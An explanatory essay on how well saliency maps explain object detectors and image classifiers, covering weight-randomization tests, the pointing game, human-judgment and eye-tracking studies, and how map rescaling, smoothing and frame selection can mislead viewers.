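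A second test, called the data dependency test, alters the images instead of shuffling labels. Hogan added noise to drone photographs, most strongly where the map was brightest, and ran the detector again. About 38% of the boxes no longer had a match, and the confidence of the rest fell by 77.5% on average. Heavy noise anywhere on these small objects might have done similar damage, so the test also needed a control with the same amount of noise elsewhere.

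Hogan also extended the pointing game, which uses only a map's brightest pixel. In the "wrapping game", a computer selects all pixels above a brightness threshold, wraps an outline around them like a rubber band, and calculates its IoU with the object's outline. It repeats this at different thresholds and reports the highest average IoU. On driving images from the summer, Grad-CAM scored 0.355.

When the detector was very confident, the maps concentrated near the middle of the object, which made the rubber band too small at most brightness levels. Hogan calls these maps uninformative and attributes them to the architecture, since YOLO detectors predict the centre of each box. But if the centre matters most to the detector, such a map is faithful, even though it scores poorly in the wrapping game for not covering the object.

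Accurate maps for two architectures may also differ because the detectors use different evidence. Hogan compared Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 on one photograph of a black car, using KernelSHAP, a covering method that estimates Shapley values for groups of similar pixels. Both maps highlighted part of the rear window and the road under the bumper, but the left brake light had more weight in YOLOv5's map. This could reflect a real difference between the detectors, but it is only one image, and the pixel groups also differed slightly.

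Planting a cue in the training images gives a firmer answer. Hogan trained one YOLOv5 detector on drone photographs with a marker in the middle of every car, and a control detector on the same photographs without markers. The first detector labeled one car a "van" when the marker was absent, but both detectors found the car when it was present. KernelSHAP showed the marker as strong evidence for the first detector and as slightly harmful for the control. This comparison changes one thing that a working detector has learned, rather than replacing the detector with a useless one as a randomization test does.

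Hogan also measured how often the map's peak fell on the marker, which comes close to the benchmark missing from the hydrant experiment. The rate was 92% for the first detector, but a bright spot drawn in the middle of every box would have scored about 100%, because the markers were there. The same measurement on the control detector would show how much of the 92% came from the marker's position. The method also covers only the box and a margin around it, so it could not find a cue as far away as the Earth behind a satellite.

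### The Earth frame with random weights

PEEK and Eigen-CAM would fail part of the weight test because neither uses weights from layers after the one it maps. If an engineer randomized the satellite detector's weights from the output backwards, the maps at module 7 would stay the same until the randomization reached that module, long after the detector had stopped finding solar panels. Even the maps at module 22, the strongest evidence for PEEK, would not change when the engineer randomized module 24, which makes the predictions.

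If the maps are only meant to show what a layer has extracted from the image, the fair test would be to randomize the modules up to and including that layer. The result is hard to predict. Some contrast would probably survive, because a filter with any weights responds uniformly to an even black sky and unevenly to a textured surface. Both the Earth and the satellite might still stand out from the sky.

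Comparing the Earth with the satellite is more informative. Suppose, as an invented example, that the Earth is 40% as bright as the satellite on the trained detector's PEEK map. The engineer randomizes modules 0 to 7 twenty times and makes a map each time. If the Earth is still about 40% as bright on average, PEEK's apparent preference for the satellite comes from the picture and the formula rather than from training. If the Earth is usually as bright as the satellite, training has made the layer respond more to satellites. The engineer should make the same comparison for Eigen-CAM, using the raw values before software rescales them.

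Scrambling a detector's weights to test its saliency maps requires no retraining and could take only minutes. Meni and colleagues used only the trained detector in their comparison. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested neither PEEK nor Eigen-CAM, and Hogan ran the weight test on Grad-CAM. Even a clear pass would not show whether the detector's later modules use the response to the Earth.

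## People asked to judge the maps

Petsiuk and colleagues also asked people to judge D-RISE's maps. They made maps for YOLOv3, which has an mAP of 55.3% on COCO, and for the smaller YOLOv3-Tiny, which has 33.1%. They chose 242 objects that both detectors had found and labelled correctly, so that people couldn't tell from the detections which detector was better. For each object, five of 32 online workers saw the photograph, the box and both maps, credited at random to "Robot 1" and "Robot 2". The workers rated which explanation was more reasonable, from 2 (the first was much better) to −2 (the first was much worse).

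The workers preferred the map from the stronger detector, YOLOv3, in 50.2% of the answers and the weaker detector's map in 27.4%. The rest presumably expressed no preference. Excluding those, about 65% of the answers favoured YOLOv3.

The study measures which map looks better to people who know nothing about either detector. Its result suggests that D-RISE's maps carry some information about the detector, because a method that always drew a spot in the middle of the box would have produced two nearly identical maps and an even split. But the preference has more than one possible explanation. For example, YOLOv3-Tiny may rely more on the background, in which case its unpopular maps could be just as faithful as the popular ones.

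YOLOv3-Tiny's maps may instead be noisier. Suppose YOLOv3 finds an object under 2,500 of D-RISE's 5,000 masks, and YOLOv3-Tiny under only 250. A patch of irrelevant background would be visible in about half of those masks, give or take 1 percentage point for YOLOv3 and 3 for YOLOv3-Tiny, so YOLOv3-Tiny's map would have about three times as much speckle. People might dislike the speckle and so pick the better detector without learning what either one relied on. Covering the regions of the image where the two maps disagree and running both detectors again would help to tell these explanations apart.

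### Tasks with a right answer

Other studies asked people to make decisions that could be wrong. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs with the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated each classifier's readiness for sale from 1 to 5.

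One classifier was sound, and another had learned from photographs in which every breed had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a canyon for the beagle. The table shows the average ratings of both.

| Maps shown | Sound classifier | Classifier trained on matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

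The testers clearly preferred the sound classifier to the faulty one with Gradient and SmoothGrad. With integrated gradients, they rated the faulty one slightly higher, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from saliency maps and rely mainly on the predictions. That fits three other faults they tested: shuffled training labels, a re-initialised last layer, and dogs of breeds the classifier had never seen. Testers rejected those classifiers because the predicted breeds were visibly wrong. But the conclusion seems too harsh for the background fault. The test photographs had the same matching backgrounds, so the predictions were presumably right and gave no warning. Most testers said that the maps did not highlight what they had expected, so the maps do seem to have influenced them. (The pasted backgrounds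 may also have looked odd, and a group without maps would have shown how much that mattered.)

The testers were still judging plausibility. They reached the right answer because the classifier did rely on the background. If a poor method had highlighted the background for a sound classifier, the same reasoning would have led them to reject the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues reused this design in the 2022 study described earlier.

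Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked a simpler question: is the classifier's label correct? Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Depending on the group, they also saw one of these:

- a Grad-CAM map;
- an Extremal Perturbation map, which marks the pixels that best preserve the classifier's confidence when the rest are hidden;
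- a heatmap from PoolNet, a separate network that finds the most eye-catching object and takes no account of the classifier;
- the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label.

The numbers are the percentages of correct answers.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday images (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
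| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| PoolNet | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

PoolNet's heatmaps contain no information about the classifier, yet they helped participants about as much as Grad-CAM's. Highlighting the dog did little to help participants, because they could already see it and needed to know whether it was the right breed. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the maps often marked the main object whether or not the label was right.

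These percentages come from a deliberately difficult set, in which the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the images. Half of the misclassified images contained faint noise added to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on the dogs. Heatmaps looked more useful when the researchers left out the noisy images and weighted the others by how common they are in practice. The classifier with a confidence threshold then scored 80.8%, people who saw only the label and confidence scored 84.8%, and people with heatmaps scored up to 88.8%. The PoolNet group also improved, so some of the improvement may come from directing people's attention to the object.

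The study also tested whether plausibility scores predict how useful a map is. For Grad-CAM on everyday images, participants' accuracy had a correlation of 0.21 with the pointing game, which accounts for about 4% of the variation, and 0.22 with overlap with the annotated box. For the other combinations of method and data set, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. These may be underestimates, because as few as two people judged each pairing of image and map, which makes the measure of usefulness noisy.

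In *HIVE* (2021), nearly 1,000 participants judged Grad-CAM and three kinds of network designed to be easier to explain. The explanations raised trust even in wrong predictions, and people could not use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the questionnaires because people differ greatly when scoring a vague quality such as similarity, and because *HIVE* hid information that two of the networks use to reach their answers. These objections mostly concern networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples, so they weaken the Grad-CAM result less.

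An engineer would care more about whether a map helps people predict what a model will do next. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and others in which maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation helped people understand an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

### Newer studies, old questions

Researchers still ask people which map they prefer. For *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants chose the "clearest and most accurate" heatmap of ImageNet photographs. They could see whether a heatmap was clear but not whether it accurately explained the network, so they probably judged accuracy by how well the heatmap matched the object. Participants were told to look for highlighted regions that were relevant without being too broad, which encouraged them to judge this way.

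*On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) openly used human expectation as its standard. Participants first marked the parts of an artwork that they considered relevant to a label such as "convex mirror" or "Virgin Mary", then ranked seven saliency maps. Because they had just marked the artwork themselves, they were likely to favor maps that resembled their own marks. That suits the study's aim of measuring agreement with people, but the ranking can't show which parts of the artwork the model used.

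*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) recruited 200 people from 21 countries for a task with a right answer. Participants saw a heatmap of a photograph that contained at least two kinds of object and, without seeing the text prompt, had to name the class that the model was focusing on. This is a good test for the fault that Grad-CAM showed in group photographs, but it shares the pointing game's weakness. A faithful map that highlights ski poles would lead people to answer "poles" and would count as a failure.

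*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested a more useful kind of explanation, from a system that answers questions about documents and marks the region each answer comes from. Seventeen participants recognised correct answers 88% of the time and wrong ones 91% of the time. When they saw only the explanation, they could work out the correct answer in 88% of the cases where the system was right, but in only 15% of those where it was wrong.

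The explanation was useful because people could check the marked text against the question. If the question is about the total on an invoice and the system marks the date, anyone can see the mistake. A detector's map rarely allows such a check, because a marked solar panel looks the same whether the detector relied on the panel or on the Earth behind it.

### Where people look when they search for cars

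Eye tracking avoids asking people for opinions. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, by Liu and colleagues, recorded where people looked while they searched driving scenes for cars, trucks and buses. Participants pressed the space bar once they thought they had found every vehicle, then clicked where they had seen them. Forty-nine people searched one set of 160 images, and 27 searched another. The researchers blurred the recorded gaze points into a heatmap for each image.

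They compared these heatmaps with saliency maps of the two detectors. The table gives average correlations, with 1 being a perfect match, for images with a partly hidden vehicle. FullGrad-CAM++ is the group's variant of Grad-CAM that keeps the gradient's location, much as ODAM does. The last column shows HAG-XAI, another of their methods, which adjusts eight numbers to make its maps as similar to human gaze as possible.

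| Detector | Grad-CAM | FullGrad-CAM++ | HAG-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

Across images, maps that matched gaze more closely were only slightly more faithful. For the group's two FullGrad-CAM methods, the correlation between the match to gaze and the insertion score was 0.18 for YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN, so the match accounted for about 3% and 1% of the variation. Neither correlation with the deletion score was distinguishable from zero.

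Yet HAG-XAI, which learned from human gaze, also got better insertion scores than the other methods on both detectors. With the same learned settings, it scored 0.133 on COCO, against 0.109 for Grad-CAM. This is the best evidence that human gaze can help explain a detector. HAG-XAI has only eight adjustable numbers, too few to learn the shape of a car, so its maps still depend on the detector's own gradients and feature maps.

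But much of the improvement may come from smoothing. When Liu and colleagues added only smoothing to their basic method for YOLOv5s, the correlation with gaze rose from 0.36 to 0.67 and the insertion score from 0.010 to 0.081. The complete method reached 0.69 and 0.084. The raw gradients in YOLOv5s are confined to a small area, so spreading them out covers more of the car, which is also where people look. One could test whether gaze contributes anything more by using only the insertion score to choose the amount of smoothing, then checking whether the maps are just as faithful.

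Gaze has other limits as a standard. The participants searched for all the vehicles at once, so their heatmaps can't be used to explain one particular detection. People can also notice a road without looking straight at it and use it to guess where cars will be. Gaze also changes with the task. In the study's experiments with image classifiers, heatmaps from people explaining a label were more faithful than those from people only naming the object.

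### How the eye goes wrong

People usually start by recognising the object. If a map highlights a satellite, they quickly think of a reason, such as the grid lines on its panels, and stop looking. They look for a fault in the map if it highlights the Earth instead. Because they examine surprising maps much more critically than expected ones, they can easily miss an unfaithful map that highlights the object. Petsiuk and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias, so they also randomized their detector's weights. D-RISE's maps then became unintelligible, as they should.

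Two maps can also look alike while ranking the pixels quite differently. Adebayo and colleagues made Gradient maps of clothing pictures for two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The structural similarity of the maps was 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was only 0.001. The outline of a shirt was probably recognizable in both.

**Choosing the clearest frame.** Suppose a method's maps look convincing in one frame out of ten, regardless of what the detector relies on. Someone who makes maps for 20 unrelated frames then has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) of finding at least one convincing map. A paper has room for only a few pictures, and researchers naturally choose clear ones. Readers of the Earth comparison see one frame of a video and can't tell whether the other frames would give the same impression.

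Researchers also select methods and settings by eye. Nguyen and colleagues dropped Gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful to participants. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number and size of D-RISE's masks partly for the visual quality of the maps. Both choices are sensible if the aim is to show people readable maps, but they favour methods whose maps look tidy. Selecting frames at random before making any maps would at least prevent researchers from choosing the frames themselves.

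**Rescaling every map.** Software usually stretches each map to fill the whole colour scale:

$$\text{displayed value} = \frac{\text{value} - \text{lowest value}}{\text{highest value} - \text{lowest value}}$$

Suppose an engineer covers one region at a time in each of two frames and records how much the detector's confidence in a solar panel's box falls. The detector gives the box a high confidence in the first frame but only 0.04 in the second.

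| Region covered | First frame, fall in confidence | First frame, displayed | Second frame, fall in confidence | Second frame, displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
| Earth | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 1.00 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |

In the second frame, the Earth is bright red and seems to be the reason for the detection. In the first, it is four times fainter, although its effect was eight times as large. If the engineer divides all the values by 0.80, the highest in either frame, the Earth gets 0.25 in the first frame and 0.03 in the second, and the second map is almost blank. This shows more accurately how little any region mattered, but it hides which region mattered most. A colour bar with the original values would let the reader see both.

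A single extreme value has the opposite effect. If one stray pixel in the first frame had the value 4, the panel's displayed value would drop from 1.00 to 0.20, and the panel would look unimportant.

Liu and colleagues also adjust the brightness of separate objects within one image. Their participants tended to look more at small vehicles than at large ones, so HAG-XAI divides each vehicle's map by that map's total brightness. If a near car's map covers 10,000 pixels evenly and a distant car's covers 100, each pixel on the distant car becomes 100 times as bright as a pixel on the near one. This makes the map look more like human gaze, but readers can no longer learn anything about the detector from the difference in brightness.

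The colour scale also distorts how people read a map. On a rainbow scale, a small rise in value can change green to yellow, so people see a border where the values increase smoothly. Shades of a single colour avoid this. The colours also need to distinguish positive values from negative ones. If the panel has a value of 0.2, the sky 0 and the Earth −0.6, rescaling these values to run from 0 to 1 gives the sky 0.75, so a region with no effect looks important.

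Smoothing a map removes speckle, but it can also move the brightest point from the background onto the object. For example, a row of six pixels might have the values 2, 2, 2, 8, 0 and 0, where the first three lie on a solar panel and the fourth is the bright edge of the Earth beside it. Replacing each value by its average with its two neighbours gives 4 for the last panel pixel and 3.3 for the Earth's edge, so the brightest point is now on the panel. The pointing game would count a hit instead of a miss, and a viewer would no longer notice that the detector responded to the Earth.

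### What looking is good for

A score can reveal only the kinds of problem its designer had in mind. Meni and colleagues had not planned to check their black-painted laboratory for stray furniture, but they brightened the frame after seeing strange shapes on the maps. Petsiuk and colleagues grouped their COCO maps automatically to look for anomalies like the source tag on the horse pictures, and found none. They made their discovery about sinks and taps by looking at average maps, not by using a score.

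Looking at the maps works well when it only has to suggest a cause of the detector's behavior, which an engineer can then test by editing images. If the suspicion is wrong, the engineer loses an afternoon. Approving a detector because its maps look right is much riskier, since no one then has a reason to check further.

Some maps are also meant to answer a particular person's question, and a map that suits one question can be useless for another. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these questions in two ways. A question can be about one answer ("Why husky?") or a comparison ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and it can concern a narrow class such as huskies or a broad group such as dogs. A map that highlights the texture of the fur may explain why a classifier chose husky over shih-tzu, but not why it chose dog over cat.

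Detectors also return positions, which raises further questions. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' photographs, the detector drew too large a box around an umbrella. An ordinary map of the umbrella would not have explained the box's size. They instead subtracted the maps for the drawn box and the correct one, as they had for the television's two labels. The difference highlighted the umbrella's handle, which they identify as the cause of the extra size.

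Elisha and colleagues want what a test measures to depend on the user's question, but they still test faithfulness on the model, and the score doesn't depend on whether viewers like the map. When the question is why the model chose one class over another, their version of the deletion test tracks the difference between the two classes' probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a television 0.6 for "microwave" and 0.3 for "television", and a map is meant to show why it favored "microwave". If removing the highlighted pixels changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.5, the classifier now favors "television", so the map has identified something that mattered to the original choice.

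The same approach would work with people. Before approving the satellite detector, an engineer wants to know whether it will still find a panel without the Earth behind it. Researchers could show participants a detection and its map, ask them to predict the answer, then replace the Earth and run the detector. Other participants would see the same detections with no map, or with a spot in the middle of the box. If people predict 80 out of 100 results correctly with the map and 78 with the spot, they have learned almost nothing about the detector from the map, however reasonable it looks.
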